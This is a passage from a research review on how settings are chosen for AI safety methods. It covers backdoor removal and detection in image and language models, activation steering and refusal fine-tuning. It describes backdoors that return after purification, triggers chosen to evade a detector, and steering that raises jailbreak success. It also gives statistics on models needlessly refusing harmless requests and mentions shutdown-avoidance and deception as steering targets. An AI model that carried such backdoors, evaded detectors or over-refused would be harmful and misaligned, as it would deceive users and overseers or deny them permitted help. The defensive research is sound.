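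How well fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends on the learning rate and on when training stops. The papers introducing two fine-tuning methods, FST and FT-SAM, each report that ordinary fine-tuning on clean images removes few backdoors. A backdoored model already classifies clean images well, so this training barely changes its parameters. A higher learning rate changes them more but can lower accuracy on clean images. A deployer who picks the setting with the highest clean accuracy will therefore tend to keep a model that is close to the original and still has the backdoor.

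### How published studies chose their settings

The broadest evidence comes from *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading security and AI conferences. Nearly 60 percent of the defences work on already trained models. Many assume access to clean data from the original training set, which people who download a model rarely have. Among the few defences that act before training, poisoned data was the second most common requirement. Abad and colleagues object that this would require a defender to have samples of every possible attack.

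They also found that most papers set their hyperparameters by experiment and gave no clear strategy for choosing them in an unknown scenario. They list bias in hyperparameter selection among the field's main problems, but did not measure how much it inflates results. The researchers who tuned these methods could see the attack success rate of every trial, so it is reasonable to suspect that it often influenced their choices, but the review does not document this for individual papers.

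Min and colleagues state that when they compared their own method with the pruning method ANP, they tried ANP thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 and reported the best result, meaning one with a low attack success rate and high clean accuracy. This selection used an oracle reference, but it favoured ANP, so it cannot have inflated their own method's lead on this measure.

Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 removal methods against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments across three data sets and four network architectures. Most of the newer methods were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones. This could be because each new method's settings suited the conditions in its own paper, or because its inventors tested it on too few attacks, so the result does not show that oracle tuning was the cause.

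### What happens when a deployer copies the default settings

A deployer without a selection signal can use the settings in the published code. Abad and colleagues did this for 16 defences in more than 3,000 experiments, which covered five attacks, four architectures and three data sets. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

The table shows average results across attacks and architectures for four of the defences when 5 percent of the training images contained a trigger. With no attack and no defence, the models averaged about 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69 percent on ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

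| Defence | What it does | Attack success, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Attack success, ImageNet-1K | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | trains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy | 20.5% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | retrains the model against image changes that cause errors | 25.9% | 38.6% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Metasift | picks out clean images before training | 47.5% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 71.1% |
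| BadExpert | flags inputs that seem to contain a trigger | 87.9% | 82.2% | 69.0% | 76.9% |

The averages exclude runs that failed or timed out, so small differences mean little, but the large ones show how badly default settings can transfer. NAD reduced the models' accuracy to chance on ImageNet-1K. Metasift did well on that dataset but ruined the models on CIFAR-100.

A deployer would notice that kind of damage and could try gentler settings. BadExpert's failure is harder to notice because it preserved clean accuracy on both data sets while most attacks still succeeded. A deployer who measured only clean accuracy would think BadExpert had worked well.

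Abad and colleagues consider default settings the only fair and realistic choice for a comparison, but concede that they probably underestimated several defences. Their results therefore show the risk of copying settings, but not how well a deployer could do by tuning on clean accuracy. They also do not measure the selection gap, because nobody tuned the same defences with the trigger for comparison.

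The review also scored each defence by how much its attack success rate varied between data sets, with lower scores meaning more consistency. Only three scored close to zero. Two of them, I-BAU and Trap and Replace, destroyed most of the clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K, which can by itself produce a consistent attack success rate. The third, PDB, failed to run on that data set.

Even a well-chosen setting may give different results from run to run. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half. A deployer without the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, so a bad run could easily go unnoticed.

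Running a defence can also reduce the accuracy of a model that has no backdoor. I-BAU left clean CIFAR-100 models with an accuracy of only 39.6 percent. A deployer who does not know whether a model has a backdoor could lose half of its accuracy when there was no backdoor to remove.

### Backdoors that return after removal

The discussion so far has treated the attack success rate, which a deployer cannot measure, as the true test of whether a backdoor remains. Min and colleagues showed that even this measure can miss a backdoor that is still mostly intact. They applied five published removal methods to backdoored models, then briefly trained each purified model again, which they call a retuning attack. On CIFAR-10, they made five passes over 1,000 images, of which between one and ten contained the trigger, depending on the backdoor attack. They used so few because, with more triggered images,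 even a model that had never had the backdoor would have learned it.

Min and colleagues also included exact purification, a method that no deployer could use. It adds the true trigger to a tenth of the clean images, keeps the correct labels, and fine-tunes the model on the result. They state that this assumes full knowledge of the trigger, and they use it to show what is possible.

The table gives averages over the four attacks, calculated from the figures for each attack on a ResNet-18 network with 5 percent of the training images poisoned.

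| Method | Clean accuracy after removal | Attack success after removal | Attack success after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 93.7% | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 93.1% | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 93.1% | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 94.0% | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI | 92.6% | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| PAM, their own method | 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Exact purification | 93.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Model that never had a backdoor | 95.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

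FST had the highest clean accuracy and the lowest attack success rate of all the removal methods, but its backdoors still came back almost completely. A researcher who used the true trigger to choose among these models would have picked one whose backdoor could be restored by fine-tuning on a handful of poisoned images. ANP's backdoors also came back, even though Min and colleagues had used the trigger to choose its threshold. This matters in practice if other people will fine-tune the model on data that an attacker can influence. Min and colleagues also reactivated the backdoors without further training of the purified model, by slightly altering the input images, which raised the attack success rate by 66 points on average.

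They mixed the parameters of the backdoored model with those of a purified one in varying proportions to find the reason, as Wang and colleagues did with original and unlearned models. With the published methods, the attack success rate tended to climb above 20 percent once more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored model, but with exact purification it stayed at 2 percent or less until the backdoored model made up over 80 percent. The published methods had stopped at the first solution with a low attack success rate, and that solution was still close to the original backdoor.

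BTI shows how much it matters to have the true trigger. It reconstructs a likely trigger from the model and then trains the model to ignore it. This is similar to exact purification, but with an imperfect copy of the trigger. After retuning, the attack worked 92.1 percent of the time with BTI and 2.2 percent of the time with exact purification. The two procedures differ in other details, so the imperfect trigger may not explain the whole gap.

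PAM starts from the same reconstructed triggers. At each training step, it moves a distance ρ from the current model back towards the backdoored one, computes the correction at that point, and applies it to the current model. This pushes the current model further from the backdoor. A larger ρ makes the final model more robust but slightly lowers clean accuracy.

A deployer could choose ρ by the rule Min and colleagues describe, which keeps clean accuracy above a set level such as 92 percent. That level cannot suit every model, since their DenseNet-161 models had less than 90 percent accuracy even before purification. On CIFAR-10 they set ρ to 0.9 for two attacks and 0.5 for the other two, but a deployer does not know which attack they face. The different values do not prove that attack success influenced the choice, because applying the accuracy rule to each model separately might also produce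 them. Any such influence probably had little effect, since they report that results changed little once ρ exceeded 0.3.

### When the deployer has some of the poisoned data

A developer who trained the model may be better off than someone who downloaded it. Suppose they inspect a random sample of their training data and find some poisoned examples. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied how to repair a model in this situation. They write

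α = number of poisoned examples found / number of poisoned examples in the training data

When α is 1, the developer can delete all the poisoned examples and retrain. When α is below 1, some poisoned examples remain in the data, so the retrained model learns the same backdoor. That model can no longer serve as the standard for unlearning methods, because a method that matched it perfectly would also reproduce the backdoor.

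In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, Goel and colleagues added a small white patch to 500 training images, 1 percent of the total, and labelled them all as the same class. They then measured accuracy on test images with the patch. Retraining did not improve this accuracy when the developer had found less than 80 percent of the poisoned images. At 80 percent, about 100 poisoned images would remain among roughly 50,000, still enough to sustain the backdoor.

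Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) removed the backdoor when the developer had found only 10 percent of the poisoned images, or 50 images. For each parameter, SSD estimates its importance to the known poisoned images and divides this by its importance to the rest of the data. It then shrinks every parameter whose ratio exceeds a threshold. This works for the white patch because a few parameters are far more important to the poisoned images than to the others, with ratios as high as 800.

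The method failed completely on another kind of bad data, in which half the images of two classes, such as cats and dogs, had their labels swapped. There the ratios stayed below 200, and no small group of parameters caused the confusion. When it removed the patch backdoor, SSD also lowered accuracy on unaffected images by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 points on CIFAR-100.

Goel and colleagues call the choice of hyperparameters "a surprisingly tricky question" in this setting. Overall validation accuracy is a poor guide, because the backdoor affects so few inputs. Accuracy on the poisoned images would be a better one, but the developer may not know their correct labels. They propose scoring each setting by

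½ × validation accuracy + ½ × share of known poisoned images whose predicted class changes

A developer can compute this score without the true labels. It is more informative than clean accuracy because the known poisoned images contain the trigger and show fairly directly whether it still works. But the score counts any change of class as success, even a change to another wrong class. It also allows a large drop in validation accuracy. A setting that lowers it by 9 points still scores higher if it changes the predictions for just 10 percent more of the poisoned images.

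It is less clear which measure Goel and colleagues used to choose settings for SSD. They tried ten thresholds with five shrinking strengths each and, according to their appendix, picked the "best result" of these 50 runs for each data point. They may have judged this by their proposed score, which deployers can compute, or by accuracy on triggered test images, which requires having the trigger. The choice matters because SSD was very sensitive to its settings. In their tests at α = 0.5, only a few of the settings that best preserved ordinary accuracy also removed the backdoor. They did not compare the two ways of choosing, so the selection gap is unknown.

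The search also slows the method down. One SSD run took 1.8 minutes on average, compared with 50 minutes for retraining, but 50 runs would take about 90 minutes. The search is still worthwhile when α is below 1 and retraining does not work.

A developer should also be cautious about the 10 percent figure, because Goel and colleagues assumed that the known images were a random sample of the poisoned ones and that no clean image was flagged by mistake. A detector that finds only the most obvious poisoned images would give a less representative sample.

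### Tuning a detector on a planted backdoor

Someone with only a finished model and a few clean examples can still create a backdoor whose trigger they know. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to tune a detector. The paper argues that a deployer should look for a backdoor before trying to remove one, since removal can harm a model that has none. It notes that many earlier detectors need known clean models to set their hyperparameters, although a deployer who had a clean model for the task could use that model instead. The same objection applies to tuning unlearning methods with retrained models.

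Their detector is for language models that sort text into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. For each class t, it searches for a phrase z that pushes texts from other classes towards t. Its basic score is

M(z) = average of [p(s) − p(t)]

where p(s) is the probability that the model gives to a text's true class s after someone adds the phrase, and p(t) is the probability of the suspected target class. A low score means that the phrase changes the model's answers strongly.

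On its own, this score mostly finds words that naturally suggest the class. Li and colleagues planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in a small model so that it would label negative reviews positive. Among single words, "Effective" had the lowest score and "seriously" came 830th. They therefore added a penalty:

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

C(z) is high when the phrase moves the model's activations in one chosen layer in the same direction as ordinary texts of class t do. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" rises to second place with 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8.

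The layer and λ are the settings to tune. Li and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Make ten copies of the suspect model and fine-tune each on a random part of the clean examples.
2. Make ten more copies and plant a backdoor in each, with the trigger "nb cf" and a random target class.
3. Choose the layer in which the planted trigger moves the activations most clearly away from the ordinary features of its target class.
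4. Run the detector on all 20 copies with several values of λ. Keep the value that finds the most planted backdoors while raising false alarms on fewer than 10 percent of the copies without one.

They then tested the detector on two other triggers, "mb" and "Tell me seriously", in four language models and two classification tasks. Across all tests, the version that searches actual words found the backdoor and its correct target class in 448 of 480 poisoned models and raised false alarms on 5 of 80 clean ones. In one setting, where a 4-billion-parameter model sorted questions by topic, it found 38 of 40 backdoors and raised a false alarm on one of ten clean models. With λ set to 0, it found none and raised false alarms on all ten.

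This is good evidence that tuning on one trigger can work for another, since "Tell me seriously" looks nothing like "nb cf". The detector missed 32 of the 480 backdoors, so the selection gap is at most about 7 percentage points, even compared with a perfect oracle.

On the two-class task, the detector also needs a threshold for deciding when a score is suspicious. Li and colleagues set it to 0.9, but they document this choice less well than other parts of the procedure. They illustrate it with clean and poisoned models that contain "Tell me seriously", which is also a test trigger, so knowledge of the test may have influenced the threshold. The effect was probably small, because the seven-class task uses a statistical test instead of this threshold and had a detection rate of 94.5 percent, compared with 92.5 percent on the two-class task.

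The method has a weakness when the suspect model is poisoned, because all 20 copies then contain the attacker's backdoor, including the ten meant to be clean examples. If the detector finds that backdoor in one of those ten, the deployer counts the detection as a false alarm and may reject a value of λ that works. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the planted backdoor may be a second one, but they do not test how this affects the choice of settings. They report one layer for each model and the same λ throughout, not settings chosen separately for each suspect model.

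The search takes a fair amount of computing. The faster version of the detector needs about 20 minutes on one high-end processor for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so testing 20 copies would take nearly seven hours for each value of λ.

An attacker who knows the method can also choose a trigger that the penalty suppresses. When Li and colleagues used "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for the positive class, the detector missed all ten poisoned models. Such a trigger is easier to find in other ways, because many other words of praise also sometimes set off the backdoor. A filter that looks for out-of-place words removed the trigger from the inputs. But a deployer who had tuned only on "nb cf" would have had no warning that the detector could fail this way.

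### Whether a planted backdoor can stand in for a hidden one

A deployer could use a planted backdoor in the same way to tune a removal method, increasing the strength of the removal until the known trigger stops working. This assumes that the hidden backdoor disappears at about the same strength. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on a related question, whether removing one backdoor also removes others.

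The experiments used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each containing up to eight backdoors. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Two backdoors made the model switch to French or German, two made its text positive or negative in tone, and two made it write entirely in capitals or lower case. The last two made it write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

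To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. They inserted its trigger in 1 percent of the samples and left the text after it unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. As a control, they trained another copy on the same kind of text without triggers. All the backdoors survived in the control, so further training alone did not explain the results.

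In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly, and their triggers still worked nearly every time after backdoors from other groups were removed.

A deployer who relies on a planted backdoor may stop the removal process too early. Once the trigger for a planted language-switching backdoor no longer works, an attacker's backdoor that produces a fixed sentence may still be fully active. Planting a fixed-sentence backdoor would be a harder test, but the failed transfer from "Bob" to French shows that removing one does not guarantee the removal of other kinds.

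Bouger and colleagues could largely explain which removals carried over. For each attention head and each of the network's other main components, they measured how much a removal changed the activations on inputs with a given trigger. They compared these changes with those from removing that trigger's own backdoor, and added up the differences. The smaller the total, the less often the trigger still worked. The rank correlation between the total and the attack success rate averaged between 0.88 and 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models and was 0.72 in Gaperon, an 8-billion-parameter model. The attack success rate usually stayed high until the total fell below a certain level, and then dropped sharply.

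A deployer cannot use this measure to decide when to stop, because it requires both the hidden trigger and a model from which someone has already removed it. A deployer would have the same problem choosing the share of training samples that contain the planted trigger. Raising that share made removal carry over more strongly, but the researchers could see this only because they knew all the triggers.

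Gaperon is a more realistic test because its developers had planted the French and German backdoors during its original training. Removing either one also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added much later, weakened both. A deployer can therefore weaken a backdoor that has been in the model from the start by adding another one later and removing it.

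All eight triggers had the same form, however, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. An attacker's trigger could be a common phrase or a single character. Bouger and colleagues' removal method also trains directly on the planted trigger, which pruning and ordinary fine-tuning do not. A planted backdoor might therefore be a better guide to how strongly to apply those two methods, because the deployer would treat the planted and hidden backdoors the same way. Testing this would require planting two different backdoors, tuning the method on one, and comparing the result with the setting that works best on the other.

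## Choosing the layer and strength in activation steering

Activation steering is easier to tune than backdoor removal. Someone who steers a model knows which behaviour they want to change, so they can collect examples of it and test every setting on them, which a deployer can't do for a backdoor whose trigger they don't know. Tuning still depends on whether the examples cover everything that the steering might change.

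### The steering equation

In symbols, steering at layer l is

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation that layer l outputs at a given token (a list of numbers, often several thousand long), v is the steering vector and α is the strength. If α is 0, the model behaves as usual, and a negative α pushes it away from the behaviour that v represents.

The most common way to compute v uses contrasting examples. To make a model less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with users whatever they say), a researcher collects questions, each with one answer that flatters the user and one that does not. They run the model on all these texts and record h at layer l, often at the last token. The steering vector is the difference between two averages:

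v = (mean of h over texts with the behaviour) − (mean of h over texts without it)

Both groups contain the same questions in the same format, so what they have in common mostly cancels out, leaving largely the difference between flattery and frankness. A negative α then steers the model towards frankness.

Each layer has its own v, and some layers work much better than others. Cui and Chen (2025) found in *Painless Activation Steering* that the middle layers usually worked best, around layer 14 in models with 32. They suggest this may be because earlier layers are still processing the question, while later ones are already settling on an answer. But a model has many middle layers, and the best one often differs between behaviours and between models.

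The best strength varies too. At α = 1, steering moves the activation by the full distance between the two averages, and Cui and Chen recommend a strength of about 1. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models for two purposes with vectors of this kind, and their searches chose quite different strengths:

| Purpose | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B | Gemma 2B |
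|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer needless refusals | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Relying on supplied text over memory | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Researchers can't predict the right strength from the model or the purpose alone, so they usually run a new sweep for each combination. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sweep of 22 layers and five strengths, which takes 110 steered runs for one behaviour in one model. In each run the model answers all the validation questions, and someone has to score the answers.

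### Tuning on held-out questions

Cui and Chen chose the settings and measured the final score on separate questions. They steered three models on 18 sets of multiple-choice questions: ten on social bias, three on moral judgement, two on truthfulness and sycophancy, and three on knowledge and reasoning. They split each set into training, validation and test questions in the ratio 3:1:1. They computed the vector from the training questions, in one variant as the difference between the correct answers and the model's own wrong answers. They chose the layer (from 8 to 25) and the strength (from 0.25 to 32) by validation accuracy, and repeated the procedure 15 times for each task.

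Vectors built from the model's own answers raised test accuracy by 10.1 points on bias, 5.2 on moral judgement, and 34.8 on truthfulness and sycophancy. Steering did not reliably help with knowledge and reasoning. The test questions were not used to choose the settings, so tuning on the test set cannot explain these gains.

A deployer would need a lot of labelled data to copy this procedure, since Cui and Chen used up to 2,400 training questions per task plus a validation set. Public benchmarks can supply some of this data, but real users rarely ask multiple-choice questions. Cui and Chen therefore also removed the answer options from the ten bias tasks and had GPT-4o grade the free-text answers. Steering still helped on all ten, although accuracy was lower than with the options. However, the questions still came from the same benchmark rather than from real users.

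Cui and Chen's validation score covered only the target task, so it missed damage to the models' general knowledge. After steering on the sycophancy task, the models lost an average of 21 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. After steering on the truthfulness task, they lost 13. The search had chosen strengths as high as 32 for sycophancy and 8 for truthfulness. When Cui and Chen limited the strength to 5, the average loss fell to 9 points. A deployer could catch this kind of damage by adding general-knowledge questions to the validation set.

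In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) first chose and scored settings on the same questions, then tested how much this reuse mattered. They compared sources of activations to find which make the best steering vector. One source was the activation at the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, just before the model starts to answer. Another was the average activation over a finished answer that shows the behaviour. They tested these and other sources on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry, refusing to answer or talking nonsense.

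Each vector came from 16 source prompts. The steered models then answered 1,950 ordinary questions, and another language model judged whether each answer showed the target behaviour and was still readable. For each source, Ye and colleagues searched over the layer that supplied the vector, the layer that received it, and the strength. Their main results are the best scores from this search, and they warn that a deployer who chose a setting in advance might get lower scores.

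For the check, they randomly split the questions into validation and test sets, chose all three settings using only the validation questions, and scored them on the test questions. They did this for five different splits. The table shows how much higher the prompt's last token scored than the average over a finished answer. The first column of results is the difference between their main scores.

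| Model | Lead when the same questions chose and scored the setting | Lead on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7 points | 19.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3 points | 28.7 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.5 points | 28.1 points |

The lead shrank by only 2 or 3 points. Another source, which added worked examples to the prompt, led by 25 to 41 points on held-out questions.

Tuning on the test questions raised the scores of both sources, so some of the inflation cancels out in these differences, as it did when Fregonara and colleagues ranked test-tuned classifiers. The individual scores may have been inflated by more than 2 or 3 points.

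A deployer could easily copy the held-out version. It needs only everyday questions and a language model to judge the answers, because the target is a behaviour the deployer can describe.

### Choosing the layer from the activations

Hundia and colleagues tried to shorten the sweep by choosing the layer before steering at all. At each layer, they place every training example on the straight line that runs through the two group averages, and compute

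d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the examples with and without the behaviour, and s₊² and s₋² are the variances within each group. A high d′ means that the groups are far apart compared with their scatter. The calculation needs no further runs of the model, because it uses the activations already recorded to compute v. Earlier researchers had used d′ to predict which data sets would produce effective steering vectors.

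The tests covered three models and five behaviours: sycophancy, hallucination, a preference for immediate rewards, a wish to avoid being shut down, and willingness to accept correction. For multiple-choice questions, each behaviour had 300 training, 50 validation and 50 test examples. The researchers compared the full sweep with searching only the layer with the highest d′, and with searching the top three layers. They used the validation examples to choose the strength and, if there was more than one candidate, the layer.

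The experiments on free-text answers used 128 training, 32 validation and 32 test examples, and covered three ways of computing v. The table shows the median share of the full sweep's improvement that each shorter search achieved.

| Type of answer and source of v | Top layer (5 runs) | Top three layers (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
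| Free text, last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Some shortfalls were much larger than the medians. When Hundia and colleagues steered Llama towards hallucination with a vector from the last token before the response, the score rose from 0.28 without steering to 0.60 with the top three layers and 0.97 with the full sweep. The test sets were also small, and the median shortfall of 2 points for the top three layers in the multiple-choice tests is one question out of 50. On sycophancy, the setting chosen for Llama from those layers lowered test accuracy from 86 to 82 percent.

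These percentages measure what a deployer loses by searching fewer layers. They do not measure a selection gap, because the full sweep also used the validation set. A deployer would still need scored answers to choose the strength.

For free text, a deployer could produce the necessary data. Hundia and colleagues had each model write its own contrasting responses under opposite instructions, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the steered answers. They also rejected any setting that garbled more than a few of the 32 validation answers, because a judge can mistake gibberish for successful steering towards hallucination.

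They then tested whether activations could replace the judge. After steering, they ran each answer through the unsteered model and checked which side of the midpoint between the two averages its activations fell on. On multiple-choice questions, this check was almost always right for three of the five behaviours but close to guessing for the other two. It was also unreliable for free text, so a deployer could not yet depend on it to choose the strength.

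### COAST and the exhaustive sweep

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison with an oracle for steering models that control robot arms. It measures how often the robot completes a task, such as opening a drawer or putting a mug in a microwave, not whether it behaves safely. Task success is also easy for a deployer to label, for example by checking whether the drawer is open.

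COAST multiplies the activations by a matrix instead of adding a vector:

h′ = Mh, with M = (1 − β)I + βC

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged, and β is the steering strength. The matrix C is computed from activations recorded during successful and failed attempts. It keeps directions in which activations vary a lot during successes but not during failures, and weakens the rest. Its aperture setting controls how much of the variation it keeps.

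The full grid has up to 240 combinations of layer, aperture, strength and variant of the method. Miao and colleagues narrow it in three steps:

1. Choose the layer at which C lets through the most variation overall.
2. At that layer, keep the apertures at which the matrices for success and failure overlap by 0.85 to 0.95, where 1 means that they are identical up to scale.
3. Try only the strengths 0.1 and 0.3.

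They compared the result with the best setting from an exhaustive sweep, their oracle.

| Robot model and benchmark | Full grid | Settings tried | Share of the oracle's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 240 | 7 (2.9%) | 92.8% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 120 | 10 (8.3%) | 93.4% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 240 | 18 (7.5%) | 92.1% |

The shortcut thus recovered about 93 percent of the oracle's success rate using 3 to 8 percent of the grid. That figure is a share of the total success rate, whereas Hundia and colleagues report a share of the improvement. GR00T already succeeded in 59 percent of attempts without steering, and the best variant of COAST averaged 75 percent. If the oracle also averaged about 75 percent, GR00T without steering would already reach 79 percent of the oracle's success rate, and the shortcut would have achieved only about two thirds of the oracle's improvement.

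The shortcut also depended on earlier success data. Miao and colleagues excluded a strength of 0.5 because it had done harm on every benchmark in preliminary experiments. They justify their range for the overlap by citing how success varied with overlap on LIBERO, one of the benchmarks in the comparison. They leave open whether the procedure would work for other kinds of robot model.

It is less clear how the settings behind COAST's main results were chosen. The COAST paper reports using 15 attempts per task to build C and choose settings, and 30 separate attempts for the final score. But appendix captions describe each task's result as the best success rate over a sweep, which could mean that the settings were also chosen using the scored attempts. The paper does say that the strength of a competing method, which adds a vector, was chosen using the evaluation attempts. This favours the competitor,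 unless COAST's results are also the best of a sweep on those attempts.

### When the validation set leaves out the failure

Ordinary validation seems to work for steering when the validation examples resemble the test examples. Cui and Chen found gains on questions they had not used for tuning, and the results of Ye and colleagues' comparison barely changed when they chose the settings on separate questions. How well validation works when the test inputs are of a different kind is less certain.

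Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, restored honesty in models whose instructions told them to deceive users. They chose the layer, strength and token positions that gave the most honest answers while keeping at least 90 percent of the normal coherence. Their description of the honesty data lists 50 training and 112 test scenarios but no validation set, so they may have chosen these settings on the test scenarios. The same honesty vector also raised scores on a separate honesty benchmark and reduced deception in a game between AI agents. This is good evidence that the vector carries over to new situations, but the best strength could differ between them.

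Goyal and Daumé found a case where a sensible validation set missed a serious failure. They wanted models to stop refusing harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They built the vectors from 256 training examples and used 100 validation examples to choose the strength, the layer and the token position. Their selection signal was

(share of needlessly refused requests answered) − (share of harmful requests answered)

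Deployers can use this signal because public collections contain both kinds of request. It also accounts for safety, because a setting scores badly if it makes the model answer harmful requests.

They tested five methods. The first used the difference between the two groups' averages, and the second used the weights of a linear classifier that separates the groups. The third trained the vector directly to make the desired answers more likely, and the fourth combined this training with the classifier method. The fifth removed a direction associated with needless refusal, after taking out part of what that direction shared with proper refusal. In the main experiment, all five used harmful requests when building the vector, to preserve proper refusals.

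The final tests used new requests. For the adversarial test, Goyal and Daumé combined 100 harmful requests with 25 publicly known prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, to make 2,500 inputs. A separate model judged whether the answers were harmful. The table averages the five methods' individual results before and after steering.

| Model | Needlessly refused requests answered | Safe answers, ordinary harmful requests | Safe answers, adversarial prompts |
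|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 91% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 92% | 88% → 88% | 60% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 95% | 95% → 90% | 92% → 82% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 76% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 46% |

Safety on adversarial prompts fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by between 5 and 30 points. On ordinary harmful requests, the changes ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 5, and most were not statistically significant. A deployer who looked only at the first two columns of results would think steering had made the models more helpful with little loss of safety.

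Harmful requests inside adversarial prompts produced activations much closer to those of harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. Steering makes the model more willing to answer requests with activations like these, which may explain why it also made the adversarial prompts more likely to succeed. Testing on the validation set could not detect this effect because the only harmful requests in it were plain ones.

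The same pattern appeared without any attack in a second experiment, where Goyal and Daumé steered the models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The steering worked, and accuracy without any text changed by no more than 7 points. However, when the text was on the right topic but did not contain the answer, accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points in all 20 combinations, because the models relied too much on it.

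Goyal and Daumé did not repeat the selection with adversarial prompts in the validation set, so it is unknown how much of the harm came from the choice of settings. A lower strength might have kept most of the resistance to attacks, or every setting that reduced needless refusals might have weakened it. In Llama 3.1 8B, resistance fell most with the method that reduced needless refusals most and least with the method that reduced them least, which fits a trade-off that tuning could adjust but not remove.

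A deployer could add known adversarial prompts from public collections to the validation set. Goyal and Daumé consider this a natural step but warn that the result may not hold against new attacks. Similarly, a backdoor detector that Li and colleagues tuned on one trigger failed on a different kind of trigger.

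## Refusal training and keeping safety through fine-tuning

The requests used to tune refusal training may differ from those that people send later, a weakness that Goyal and Daumé also found in steering. A developer can collect or write harmful requests but cannot know which ones will arrive after release. Experiments use a benchmark in place of those future requests, so the oracle reference here is a labelled set of the requests or attacks that the model will face. Researchers often choose settings with the same benchmark and automated judge that they use for the final score.

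### Balancing harmful and harmless examples

Developers usually teach refusal after a model's general training, by fine-tuning it on examples of refusals or by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, had two Llama models answer many candidate prompts and recorded how often a judge rated the answers harmful. They then fine-tuned each model on the prompts that most often drew harmful answers, paired with the model's own safe answers. The attack success rate on the WildJailbreak benchmark fell from 11.5 percent for the larger model and 20.1 percent for the smaller one to between 1 and 3 percent for both. But the models also refused more harmless prompts that look like attacks, with the refusal rate rising from 14 to 22 percent before the training to 74 to 94 percent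 afterwards.

Adding an equal number of such harmless prompts to the training data reduced these needless refusals to between 30 and 51 percent in the larger model and between 52 and 72 percent in the smaller one. The attack success rate rose by 2 to 6 points. A developer who looked only at attack success would choose the mix without harmless prompts, so the selection signal has to include both harmful and harmless requests. Goyal and Daumé used a signal that included both when they steered models against needless refusals.

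### How better settings preserved refusal

Later fine-tuning can undo some refusal training even when the new data are harmless. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 everyday instructions with answers. After fine-tuning with the usual settings, the model gave unsafe answers to 16 percent of 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench benchmark.

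They varied the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples in each training step), the number of passes through the data, and gradient accumulation, which averages the gradients from several batches before updating the parameters. The best settings they found reduced the number of prompts that got unsafe answers from 83 to 24, or 4.6 percent. The model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of how well it follows instructions, rose from 4.46 to 4.89.

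Kim and colleagues suggest that small batches and high learning rates push the model out of the region of parameter values in which it still refuses. When they added random noise to the parameters, refusals disappeared at a noise level that lowered usefulness only slightly. A developer who chooses fine-tuning settings by usefulness alone could therefore lose much of the model's safety without noticing.

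The choice of fine-tuning data also matters. After fine-tuning on a similarly sized sample from ORCA, another instruction set, the model gave no unsafe answers to the 520 prompts.

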